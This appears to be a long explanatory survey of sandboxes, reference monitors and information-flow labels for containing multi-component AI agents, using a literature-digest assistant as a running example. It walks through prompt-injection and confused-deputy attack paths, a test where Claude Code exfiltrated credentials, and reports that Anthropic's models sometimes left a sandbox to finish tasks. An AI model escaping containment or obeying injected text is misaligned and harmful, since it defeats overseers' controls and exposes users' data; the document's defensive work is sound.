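# Operating-system sandboxes and black-box monitors for the components of an AI system

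## What it means to put an operating layer around an AI's components

An operating layer for AI is software, sometimes backed by hardware, that controls access to everything the parts of an AI system use, such as files, network connections, passwords and computing time. Each part must request what it needs from the layer, which grants the request, refuses it or passes it to a person. The idea comes from ordinary operating systems, which have controlled programs' access to machines for more than fifty years.

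The idea of an operating layer applies to AI because many AI products are no longer a single model. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), one application may contain a planner, specialised agents, document retrieval, lasting memory, adapters for tools, identity services and human approval points. In this field, an agent is a model that uses tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. The harness is the program that runs the loop and turns the model's outputs into actions. A component is any part that runs separately, whether a model, a tool, a memory store or a sub-agent.

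For example, an assistant might follow the scientific literature for a research group. Every week it finds new papers on the group's subject, reads them, recalculates a few statistics, files notes and mails a digest. Its five components have quite different needs.

| Component | Work | Needs | Can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Splits the task into steps and picks the component for each | The group's question, the results of earlier steps, computing time | The web, the group's files, the mail account |
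| Page-reading model | Reads papers and web pages and returns summaries | Pages from publishers and preprint sites, use of the library login, computing time | The group's files, the mail account |
| Code runner | Runs short programs for statistics and figures | The data tables for the job, a scratch folder, processor time | Any network connection, any password |
| Memory store | Keeps notes and references from week to week | Its own disk space | The web, the mail account |
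| Mail sender | Sends the digest | One mail server, use of the mail account, the text and the addresses | The web, the notes, the data tables |

The planning model and the page-reading model may well be two running copies of the same model, differing only in what each is allowed to access.

The easiest way to build the assistant is to run all five components inside one program under a researcher's own account, which ignores the last column. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), a report on a sandbox for coding agents, explains that an agent run this way can read every file that the person who launched it can read, and can use every credential in its environment. The page-reading model could then use the mail password, which it doesn't need for reading papers. An attacker could exploit this access through prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that makes it follow the attacker's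 instructions. The ordinary operating system does not prevent any of this, and following a single request shows why.

### How an operating system answers a request

Suppose the code runner has to open a table of results. Only the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, can access the disk directly. The kernel controls memory, files, devices and processes (running programs, each with its own memory). The code runner therefore makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel for something a program cannot do itself.

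1. The program leaves the file's name, and the kind of access it wants, where the kernel will look for them. Then it executes a special instruction.
2. The processor switches into a privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The program has no say in where it lands.
3. The kernel looks up which user the program runs for and compares that user with the permissions recorded for the file.
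4. If the permissions allow it, the kernel opens the file and returns a number, which the program quotes whenever it reads or writes. If they do not, the program gets an error code.

Network connections work the same way, but the kernel seldom blocks them. On most machines, any program can contact any address unless someone has set up a rule against it.

Hardware has to guarantee the switch into privileged mode. Saltzer and Schroeder explain this switch with a single processor bit in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. While the bit is off, a program can reach only the memory between two limits, which it cannot move. The program can turn the bit on only by an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the kernel (which they call the "supervisor"), so it never runs its own code with privilege. More generally, they picture a wall around each protected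 object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door.

The kernel decides what to allow based on the user making the request, and all five of the assistant's components run as the same user, so this guard can't distinguish between them.

A sandbox limits what one program can read, change or contact while it runs. Nono relies on kernel features that remove rights from a process, Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Help Net Security reports that these limits last as long as the process does. Components that share a process also share its limits. *Quine* (2026), which proposes running agents as ordinary operating-system processes, criticizes agent frameworks for keeping many agents as objects inside one application and so rebuilding machinery, such as scheduling, that the kernel already has. This design also weakens protection, which is a more serious problem than the duplicated work,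 because the kernel cannot distinguish between two objects inside one process and so cannot give them different rights.

### What makes the check trustworthy

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that a program "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The last column of the table applies this principle to the access a sandbox gives the assistant. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend denying access unless it has been explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal that somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been denied, and normal use may never reveal it.

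They also require complete mediation, meaning a check on every access to every object. Anderson (1972) had already proposed a mechanism for this in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but Anderson reported that commercially available systems could not withstand a user who set out to subvert them. The proposed mechanism, a reference monitor, compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user or program may use. Anderson set three criteria for it.

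- It must be tamper-proof. Otherwise whoever can alter it decides what it permits.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to be tamper-proof and small as well.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing that are demonstrably complete. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the criteria to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the reference monitor would not have met the criteria either. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely,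 and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

The Linux kernel is far larger than GCOS III was, so an operating layer built on Linux has a foundation that fails Anderson's test of size, however good the code on top is. Such a foundation is usually called the trusted computing base, which means everything whose failure would break the protection. For the code runner's sandbox, it includes the processor, the kernel and the program that sets the limits.

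Smarter checks require more trusted code. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints, so its rules can take the agent's earlier actions into account. AWS's Marc Brooker acknowledges in Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) that the design has more code to trust, including complex interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass a policy. Designers have to choose between simple checks that use little context and complex ones that nobody can fully verify, or combine the two.

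Anderson's concept also assumes, but does not provide, reliable identification of every user, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. In the assistant, this means the layer must reliably identify which component sent each request. If the page-reading model could pass for the mail sender, it could use the mail sender's permissions even if the permission list were perfect.

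Much of the 1972 diagnosis fits current agents. Anderson wrote that designers had considered only a benign environment, so their controls caught accidents and errors. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. ("Ring 0" is a processor's most privileged mode.) Within about three years, these products gained the functions of an operating system. They share the machine among several activities, control access through a fixed set of tools, and keep memory between sessions. But they treat the model as cooperative, whereas operating systems are designed for programs that may be hostile. By default, the model's output runs with the user's full authority.

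### Asking services, and judging requests without the reasons

Two further properties define the kind of layer that suits an AI made of components.

The operating layer is service-oriented, which means that components hold no resources and ask services for them. For example, the model that reads pages never has the library login. It names a paper, and a fetching service checks the site against a list, logs in and returns the text. Products have begun to work this way. OpenAI's kit for building agents separates the harness from the environment where model-written code runs, to keep credentials out of that environment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). Nono gives a tool a stand-in key, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key in the approved request.

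The argument for this arrangement predates the products. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a collection of bounded services, each of which does a task by calling on narrower services. He argued that one can control such a system at the boundaries between services even if nobody understands what goes on inside them: "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have". This holds however able the component is, and whatever private code it might use to communicate. The principle doesn't cover information the component needs for its work. The planning model has to know the group's question, for example, so the principle's usefulness depends on how the work is divided among components.

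The layer is also black-box. It monitors requests, messages and resource use, and it evaluates each request without access to the reasoning that led to it. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington gave a small example on the blog PL Perspectives in 2025. When a user types "Book my flight", the software around the model passes the text on, and the model replies with a request for the booking tool. The software calls the tool only if it is on the list of allowed tools, regardless of why the model requested it.

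The operating layer does not rely on a large model's internal computation, which is hard to interpret, or on the model's explanations, which are more output from the component under examination. Because it depends on neither, the layer can also stay in place when a developer swaps one model for another. Drexler thought the pattern of requests would itself be informative. A system that organises food production can be expected to use services for cooking and delivery, but a request to a service for making nerve poisons should raise a warning.

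An operating layer that ignores the reasons behind requests can miss attacks, especially when it checks only system calls. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that a prompt injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. Likewise, the kernel can't distinguish a permitted file write based on sound notes from one based on notes that an attacker had corrupted. The layer can catch some of these problems by checking requests while they are still in a form that people can understand. A rule can judge "Send this digest to these twelve addresses", while the kernel handles only bytes on their way to a mail server. Sharma and Shah describe the same gap starting from the instruction: a harmless-sounding request to "investigate the failed deployment" may turn into file reads, new processes, network connections and the use of credentials. Zou and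 colleagues would check at both levels, with the kernel as the backstop. That seems right, because a component that can make system calls directly can bypass a high-level check.

### From a test container to agent operating systems

Proposals to apply these tools to advanced AI go back at least a decade. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) asked how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as able as a person at most tasks, without knowing its abilities or motives. Some earlier proposals imposed severe limits, such as allowing the AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues thought competitive projects would never accept such limits, so they proposed a container instead. It would modify the software underneath the AI, using overlapping layers built largely from existing sandboxes and virtual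 machines (simulated computers with their own kernels). Their requirements included blocking unintended communication and keeping logs accurate, and they found no available software that met them all.

Their container held one AI under test. Three years later, Drexler's services gave designers many parts to isolate from one another, although the parts have turned out less narrow than he pictured. In a system like the literature assistant, one general model can fill several roles, so the layer has to set the limits through the rights it grants.

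*AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that works like an operating system for AI agents. Agents make system calls to generate text, read memory, write to storage or run a tool. A scheduler queues the calls, and a context manager can pause a model mid-answer and resume it later. An access manager checks that an agent belongs to the right privilege group before letting it read another agent's data.

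AIOS mainly addresses congestion. With up to 250 agents sharing one model that could take only one prompt at a time, AIOS cut the total running time from 152 minutes to 74. The experiments covered benchmark scores, speed and scaling, but none included an attempt to get past the access manager. The paper also mentions queries that go directly to the ordinary kernel, so some of what an agent does bypasses AIOS.

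If a layer is meant to share resources, an agent that bypasses its scheduler is a small problem because it only slows the other agents down. The same gap is fatal in a layer meant for containment, since it violates Anderson's criterion that the check must always be invoked. The term "agent operating system" covers both purposes, and the measurements that developers publish usually show which one they prioritized. The Linux distribution openEuler, which is adding support for agents, offers sandboxes, but the figures in It's FOSS's *Beyond AI Applications* (2026) are about speed, with a start-up time as low as 20 milliseconds and 100,000 sandboxes launched within 10 seconds.

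Several designs from 2026 put containment or governance first. Zou and colleagues organise AgentKernel around security and object that existing governance tools share a process with the agents they govern. Sharma and Shah's series, which began with *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), adds a layer for authority and delegation above Linux or Windows, whose kernels still manage processes and files. Both are so far arguments about architecture. Sharma and Shah state that they claim no superiority on benchmarks, and Zou and colleagues list their contributions as a diagnosis, a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems. Strands Box is working software, in developer preview on Apple computers. Its aim, which Brooker states in Anderson's spirit, is that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

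The proposals also differ on which part of an operating system the model corresponds to. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) likens it to the processor, and notes that in 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called language models the kernel process of a new operating system. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user, the software that runs it to the kernel, and its tools to system calls.

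A layer meant to contain a model has to put it in the user's place rather than the kernel's. A model in the kernel's place belongs to the trusted computing base, so any mistake it makes can be a failure of the protection. If the model is in the user's place, the layer can still refuse its requests when it is mistaken or under an attacker's influence. Li and colleagues prefer to compare the model to a processor, but they also conclude that the reference monitor has to sit outside the model, and that rules written into a model's prompt meet none of Anderson's three criteria.

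## Listing the threats and dividing the AI into components

Designers have to decide which harms to prevent before they can choose limits for an AI system. Security engineers record these decisions in a threat model, which lists the possible sources of harm, what each could do, and which parts of the system the defence relies on to work correctly.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes three sources of harm.

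- Users can misuse an agent through malice or carelessness, for instance by telling it to skip a check that annoys them.
- The model can misbehave, which means doing something harmful that nobody requested. Anthropic finds that abler models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Its own models have sometimes left a sandbox to finish a task.
- Outside attackers can work through the tools, files and web pages that an agent uses, or attack the software that runs it.

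The literature assistant faces all three threats. A researcher could paste in the wrong address list, the planning model could delete old notes to save space, and a web page could contain a prompt injection.

An internal test from February 2026 shows why Anthropic puts limits on the environment first. During a security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting harmful instructions into Claude Code, which made the model send credentials to an outside address. The model carried out the instructions in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic's defences inside the model are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the transfer, as would a file boundary that kept the credentials away from the agent. Both measures work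 regardless of who wrote the instructions or how convincing they were.

All 25 tries used the same prompt, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such tricks work in general. Models are much better at resisting attacks that arrive in a web page or a file. On one prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. An attacker can make many attempts over time against an assistant that reads new pages every week.

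### What a container has to guarantee

Babcock and colleagues could not list attackers in 2016, because the possible attacker was the AI under test. The tests that would show whether it was safe to test might themselves be unsafe. Babcock and colleagues therefore stated what a container must guarantee whatever is inside it:

1. The AI has no unintended inputs or outputs. Developers know exactly what it interacts with, and it cannot leave information behind for a later test.
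2. Logs and debugging tools show the computation that actually took place. The AI cannot choose what they show.
3. Automatic checks can shut the AI down, and it can neither remove them nor examine them in detail.
4. Developers can repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same result.
5. After a test, developers can restore the hardware to a clean state.
6. Experiments that share hardware cannot pass information to one another.

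Unplugging the network cable helps with the first requirement but not with the logs or the hardware. Some of the requirements also suit a test better than a product in daily use. To repeat one of the assistant's weekly runs, the operating layer would need a stored copy of every page the assistant read, since web pages change. A full reset would wipe the memory store, which exists to carry notes from one week to the next.

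Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as much of a burden as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or its development, and heavy containment severely reduces the system's usefulness. They thought that researchers at the time needed only light containment, but doubted that it would be enough for an AI with a demonstrated ability to improve itself.

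### One box or several

The easiest division puts the whole agent in one sandbox. NemoClaw, a wrapper from the chipmaker Nvidia, does this for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In their comparison of four such agents, Pirch and colleagues say this design confines helper programs that a tool might start. But the assistant's page-reading model would still be in the same sandbox as the mail password.

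IronClaw, a related system with more focus on security, instead runs each tool in its own sandbox. A tool can read the agent's working folder and contact web addresses on an approved list. Tools that run on a separate server are not sandboxed, so these limits don't apply to them.

Neither design divides the model's context, which is the text it works from, including the request, earlier steps and tool results. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mix trusted and untrusted material in one context, so one tool's output can change how the model uses the next tool, even when the boxes keep files and connections apart. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that holds only the data it needs.

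An earlier system, *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), did divide the context by application. It was designed for chatbots with third-party apps, such as travel booking. When these apps shared one model and one memory, a ride-hailing app could instruct the model to inflate a rival's fares. IsolateGPT gave each app its own running copy of the model and its own memory. A trusted hub passed requests between apps in a fixed format, with the user's permission. The system could do everything an undivided version could, and it took less than 30% longer for 75.73% of test queries.

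Dividing an AI system by application can combine rights that ought to be separate. A mail app reads messages from strangers and also sends mail, so an injection in a message enters a sandbox that has the right to send. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox which permits mail cannot stop a manipulated agent from putting sensitive data in a plausible email. It is better to divide the system by the data each part reads and the actions it can take, as with the literature assistant's five components.

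### Calculating reach

Designers can measure what a division achieves by calculating each component's reach, which is everything it can read, change or contact, directly or through others. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define almost the same thing as a set of operation-resource pairs. Their example is a coding assistant with a broad access token for the code-hosting site GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools on one project to summarise that project's open issues, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every project the user can access.

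A complete count of what an agent can reach has to include more than the tools named in the prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes credentials, file permissions, network routes and any service that will act for the agent. One way to make the count is to draw an arrow from each component to everything it can use or call on to act for it, then follow the arrows to find everything within reach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, also describes this approach.

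For the literature assistant, twelve pairs cover the main risks:

- reading and changing the group's files, the data tables and the notes (six pairs)
- reading mail, sending the digest to subscribers, and sending mail to anyone else (three)
- fetching papers with the library login, and contacting any other address (two)
- running code in the scratch folder (one)

| Component | Reach in one shared program | Own rights after division | Reach after division, including through the planning model |
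|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Page-reading model | 12 | 1 (fetch papers) | 6 |
| Code runner | 12 | 2 (read tables, use scratch folder) | 6 |
| Memory store | 12 | 2 (read and change notes) | 6 |
| Mail sender | 12 | 1 (send digest) | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 6 | 25 |

Dividing the AI into components removes six of the twelve pairs from the system. No component can read or change the group's files, alter the data tables, read mail, write to strangers or contact an unlisted address. Each of the other six pairs belongs to only one component.

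The last column is higher because the planning model sends requests to the other components and reads what most of them return. The mail sender is the exception, since it returns only "sent" or "failed", neither of which can carry an instruction. Anything that can mislead the planning model can indirectly use all six remaining pairs.

Counting pairs treats them all as equal, though some matter far more than others, and the worst dangers come from combinations. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule that no agent may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside within one session. The rule also covers data the agent has already read, even if it has since lost access, because the data is still in its context. Every component of the undivided assistant has all three. After division, the page-reading model has untrusted pages and a connection but no private data, while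 the code runner has private tables and no connection.

A single pair can also cover more than it appears to. Anthropic learned from an outside report that files could leave its desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, through an address on the approved list. The company now treats approving an address as granting every function available there. For the assistant, "fetch papers" should therefore include downloading from a publisher's site but not uploading to it.

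### The confused deputy

Suppose a prompt injection on a web page ends up in the page-reading model's summary. The planning model treats it as part of the task and issues an instruction to include the full data tables in the digest. The code runner is allowed to read the tables and the mail sender is allowed to send the digest, so checking each component's permissions separately would not reveal a problem.

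This is a case of the confused deputy, a trusted component that someone misleads into using its rights on their behalf. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) applies it to agent frameworks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal version. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user, and

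(user, resource) is not in R, but (agent, resource) is in R.

In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses the access it has for other work to answer. The literature assistant's case is worse because the request comes from the author of a web page, who has no rights in the system.

The check therefore needs to depend on where a request came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, which establishes whether the rights for an action exist. The other records where content came from and where it can flow, which establishes whether the content that prompted the action is allowed to trigger it. A mailbox belongs in both graphs because an agent needs permission to read it and it contains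 text from strangers.

Surapani and colleagues add that in a well-formed system, each step of delegation passes on narrower rights. This keeps a sub-agent from doing more than its parent could. It doesn't protect against a confused deputy, because the bad influence travels up to the parent in the text that the sub-agent returns.

Sub-agents are useful for handling untrusted material because they can return a few structured facts instead of the raw text. But Anthropic warns that if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than ordinary tool results because it came from the same system, this creates a new route for injections. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same weakness between agents with different rights. An agent with few rights produces a forged message, and one with more rights accepts it without checking who authorised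 it.

Malicious input can cause harm long after it is stored. Zou and colleagues describe a software team's pipeline in which one agent summarises a malicious comment on a code change and the summary goes into memory. Another agent later retrieves the summary, treats it as trusted background, and deploys harmful code. The literature assistant could fail in the same way if a note made from a bad page in March shaped the digest in June. A summary should be trusted no more than its least trustworthy source, even when the planning model and the page-reading model are copies of the same model.

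### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes the route from the web page to the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a later extension, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and none of the material that the task will involve. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
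2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter hands the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, along with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees it.
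5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the values it would receive and their records, and then allows or refuses the call.

The assistant's weekly job suits this design. The plan is to fetch new papers from the listed sites, summarise each one, run the statistics, file the notes and mail the digest to the stored addresses. An injection on a page can change the wording of a summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. In the table of reach, the page-reading model drops back to 1, and the code runner and the memory store drop to 2 each. Only the planning model stays at 6, and the total falls from 25 to 12.

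The design protects the plan better than it protects the values that pass through it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixing the plan in advance determines which calls run and in what order, but hostile data can still supply the contents of a call. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), which describes a system that builds on CaMeL's approach, gives the example of an agent asked to pay an invoice. The agent may follow exactly the right steps and still send the money to an attacker, because the invoice contained the attacker's account number. The records in steps 4 and 5 are meant to catch such cases.

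CaMeL's threat model is also narrower than Anthropic's. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it would have treated the instructions in Anthropic's February test as a legitimate task, and only a policy on the credentials or the destination could have blocked them. Girrens and Wang's threat model excludes alignment failures too. If the planning model misbehaves, it writes a bad plan, and only the rights that the operating layer grants to each component limit what that plan can do.

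### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which every piece of data carries labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains the version that agents use, which has two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label either marks it as public or private or lists the people who may read it.

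The operating layer assigns the initial labels by source. It labels a web page untrusted and public, and a table of unpublished results trusted and private. When a component combines data, the result inherits every input's restrictions, so it is untrusted if any input was untrusted and private if any input was private. If the labels list permitted readers, only people on every list may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text drawn from both.

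For simple levels, Girrens and Wang's rule for combining two pieces of data comes to this, where c is the level of confidentiality and i the level of integrity:

(c₁, i₁) combined with (c₂, i₂) = (the higher of c₁ and c₂, the lower of i₁ and i₂)

Processing never removes a restriction, so a model's summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Labels also carry over through decisions. If the plan mails a warning only when a web page contains a certain word, the mailing depends on untrusted data and is labeled untrusted too. Before a tool runs, the layer uses the combined label to check that the data is no more confidential than the tool is cleared to receive and no less trusted than the tool requires.

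In the literature assistant, suppose the group has ten members and the digest has twelve subscribers, two of whom work elsewhere.

| Data | Made from | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers | Publishers' sites | No | Anyone |
| Summaries | New papers | No | Anyone |
| Data tables | The group's research | Yes | The ten members |
| Statistics | Data tables | Yes | The ten members |
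| Digest | Summaries and statistics | No | The ten members |

The rule for the mail sender requires that the addresses come from a trusted source and that every recipient be on the digest's list of readers. The twelve addresses come from the group's own list, so they meet the first requirement. The message fails the second because two recipients are not allowed to see the statistics. The layer refuses the message, but the assistant can send the full digest to the ten members and only the summaries to the other two.

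If a hostile page gets an extra address into the page-reading model's answer, that address is labeled "untrusted" and fails the first part. A page that contains false claims still passes, because labels record where data came from, not whether it is true. The notes need labels too. Girrens and Wang store each result with its label and show later planners only a description of it, so a note from an untrusted page is still labeled untrusted when the assistant retrieves it months later.

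### The price in usefulness

Most measurements of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking, with attacks planted in the data. SPA, which writes a complete plan before any tool runs, completed 53.0% of the tasks with its labels off, and four of 949 attacks succeeded (0.4%). With labels on, no attack succeeded, but SPA completed only 29.0% of the tasks. The label check rejected about half of the plans, usually because they would have passed untrusted output from one tool to another that required trusted input.

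The rejections occur partly because SPA sets a single level of trust for everything a tool receives. If the assistant's mail sender required trusted input, it would refuse every digest, because the summaries are untrusted. Separate requirements for the addresses and the text would avoid this problem, and Girrens and Wang suggest adding such requirements. They also used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a stronger one might complete more tasks. Labels may help more than the four prevented attacks suggest, since the benchmark hardly tests attacks that lie dormant in memory.

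*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design built at Microsoft. Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, but its planner works one step at a time and can choose to open a variable. Opening one marks the planner's whole context as untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo and, using OpenAI's o1 as the model, completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner.

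Kolluri and colleagues report that label-based defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because real agents without such defences ask a person before doing anything consequential, and benchmarks do not count those interruptions. With labels, an agent can ask only when an action fails the policy check. Their own agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about labels and policies, and it reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document, so that the user approves an email containing ten tasks once instead of approving each task. People may also consider each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated.

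The biggest losses in usefulness occur when a task cannot be planned in advance. CaMeL kept successful attacks on AgentDojo near zero while remaining quite useful. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, and CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same difficulty, because each click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write branches for the situations it could foresee, which took about 41 tool calls per plan, compared with five on AgentDojo. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and attackers could still influence which branch ran by deceiving the model that viewed the screen.

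On Babcock and colleagues' scale, the same design can be light containment for one job and heavy for another. A weekly digest follows the same steps each time, so it loses little under the restrictions. A request to "follow up anything interesting in these papers" loses more, because the next step depends on what the papers contain. For that job, a designer could run a second planning model that can read pages but has no access to the data tables or the mail sender, and pass its findings to the rest of the assistant as untrusted data.

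## Choosing what separates each component from the rest

Keeping a component away from the data tables requires a mechanism that enforces the limit while the component runs. The choices range from a few rules inside the kernel to a separate set of processors. Each reduces what the component shares with its host, meaning the machine and its operating system. Anything still shared belongs to the trusted computing base. Sharing less usually makes the component slower to start, slower to run or less convenient.

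### Limits inside the host's kernel

The boundaries with the least overhead leave every component on the host's kernel and restrict what each one can see or request there. Linux has four main tools for this.

- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the network, the file tree or the list of running processes. The code runner could have a network namespace with no connections in it.
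- Control groups cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs can use. They keep the code runner from starving the other components, but they hide nothing from it.
- Seccomp filters system calls. Before carrying out a call, the kernel runs a short filter program on the call's number and its numeric arguments. The filter can't judge file names, because a program passes only the memory address of the name.
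- Landlock restricts files. A program lists the folders it needs and what it will do in them, and the kernel refuses it the rest. Newer versions also cover network ports. It needs no administrator rights.

A container, such as one that Docker runs, combines namespaces and control groups with a packaged set of files called an image. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that containers run almost as fast as ordinary programs, but they expose the host kernel's broad interface to whatever runs inside.

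Containers suit services that run for days, but a coding agent may start dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, therefore built a sandbox from Landlock and seccomp alone. The kernel handles every rule it can decide in advance. A supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that applies the policy to the component inside, handles decisions that depend on details known only at runtime, such as which address a connection will go to.

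This division saves time. *SysComb* (2026), which compares ways of filtering system calls, found that a very simple call took less than half a microsecond when the kernel checked it alone, and between 2.7 and 12 microseconds when the kernel had to consult a separate process. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, and Docker took 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. Sandlock can also run a job as a chain of stages with different limits, so the stage exposed to untrusted text has no network connection.

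All of this depends on the host's kernel working correctly, and Wang and Zheng leave kernel bugs out of their threat model. They also concede that control groups protect better against a program that tries to exhaust memory, because Sandlock's supervisor counts only the memory requested through certain calls.

The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. The kernel enforces a policy file on a process and its descendants, and a harness can write a different policy for each command. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, leaves open how Seatbelt compares with a virtual machine. A process under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but the policy also blocks requests to that kernel, so the comparison depends on the threats a designer has in mind.

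### Separate accounts on Windows

Windows had no ready-made tool suitable for sandboxing an agent. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI rejected three built-in features and then built its own sandbox for its coding agent.

- AppContainer confines an app that knows in advance what it will need. Codex runs shells, package managers and build tools that nobody can list beforehand.
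- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. Codex has to work on the user's real files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include the feature.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the user's project folder as low-trust, and then any low-trust process on the machine could have written there.

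The first prototype created an artificial identity for the sandbox and allowed a write only if both the user and that identity had permission to write to the file. This controlled writing well, but the prototype restricted network access through settings that a program could ignore. Windows Firewall could enforce a real limit, but its rules couldn't match the artificial identity, and a rule against the user would have blocked network access for everything else the user was running.

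The current version runs commands under one of two new Windows accounts, so the kernel can distinguish the agent's programs from the user's own. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them, the offline account. Setup requires administrator rights and is followed by slow background work to give the new accounts permission to read common folders. OpenAI's documentation describes this version as preferred and the prototype as a fallback. Users can also run Codex inside Windows's Linux subsystem, where the Linux sandbox applies.

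### Putting something between the component and the kernel

A WebAssembly program can't make system calls directly. A compiler translates the program into a simple instruction format, and a runtime on the host executes it inside its own block of memory. The program can't access memory outside that block and can call only the functions the host provides. WebAssembly programs also start quickly. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) measured an average of 16.9 milliseconds for a small graphics function, compared with 94.2 for the same function in a small virtual machine, although the virtual machine then computed faster. In *Kirin* (2026), the slowest starts took a fifth as long for WebAssembly services as for Docker containers. However, every program and library has to be available in this format, which is a real obstacle for a code runner that needs the usual statistics packages.

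gVisor can run most Linux programs as they are. It puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the component and the host. When the code runner asks to open a file, gVisor's kernel receives the system call and does most of the work itself, turning to the host's kernel only for a limited set of basic operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% more time for reading files in sequence. The delay on connections hardly mattered, because the models at the other end took between 500 and 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Some software fails or runs slowly, since gVisor has to imitate Linux and doesn't do so completely.

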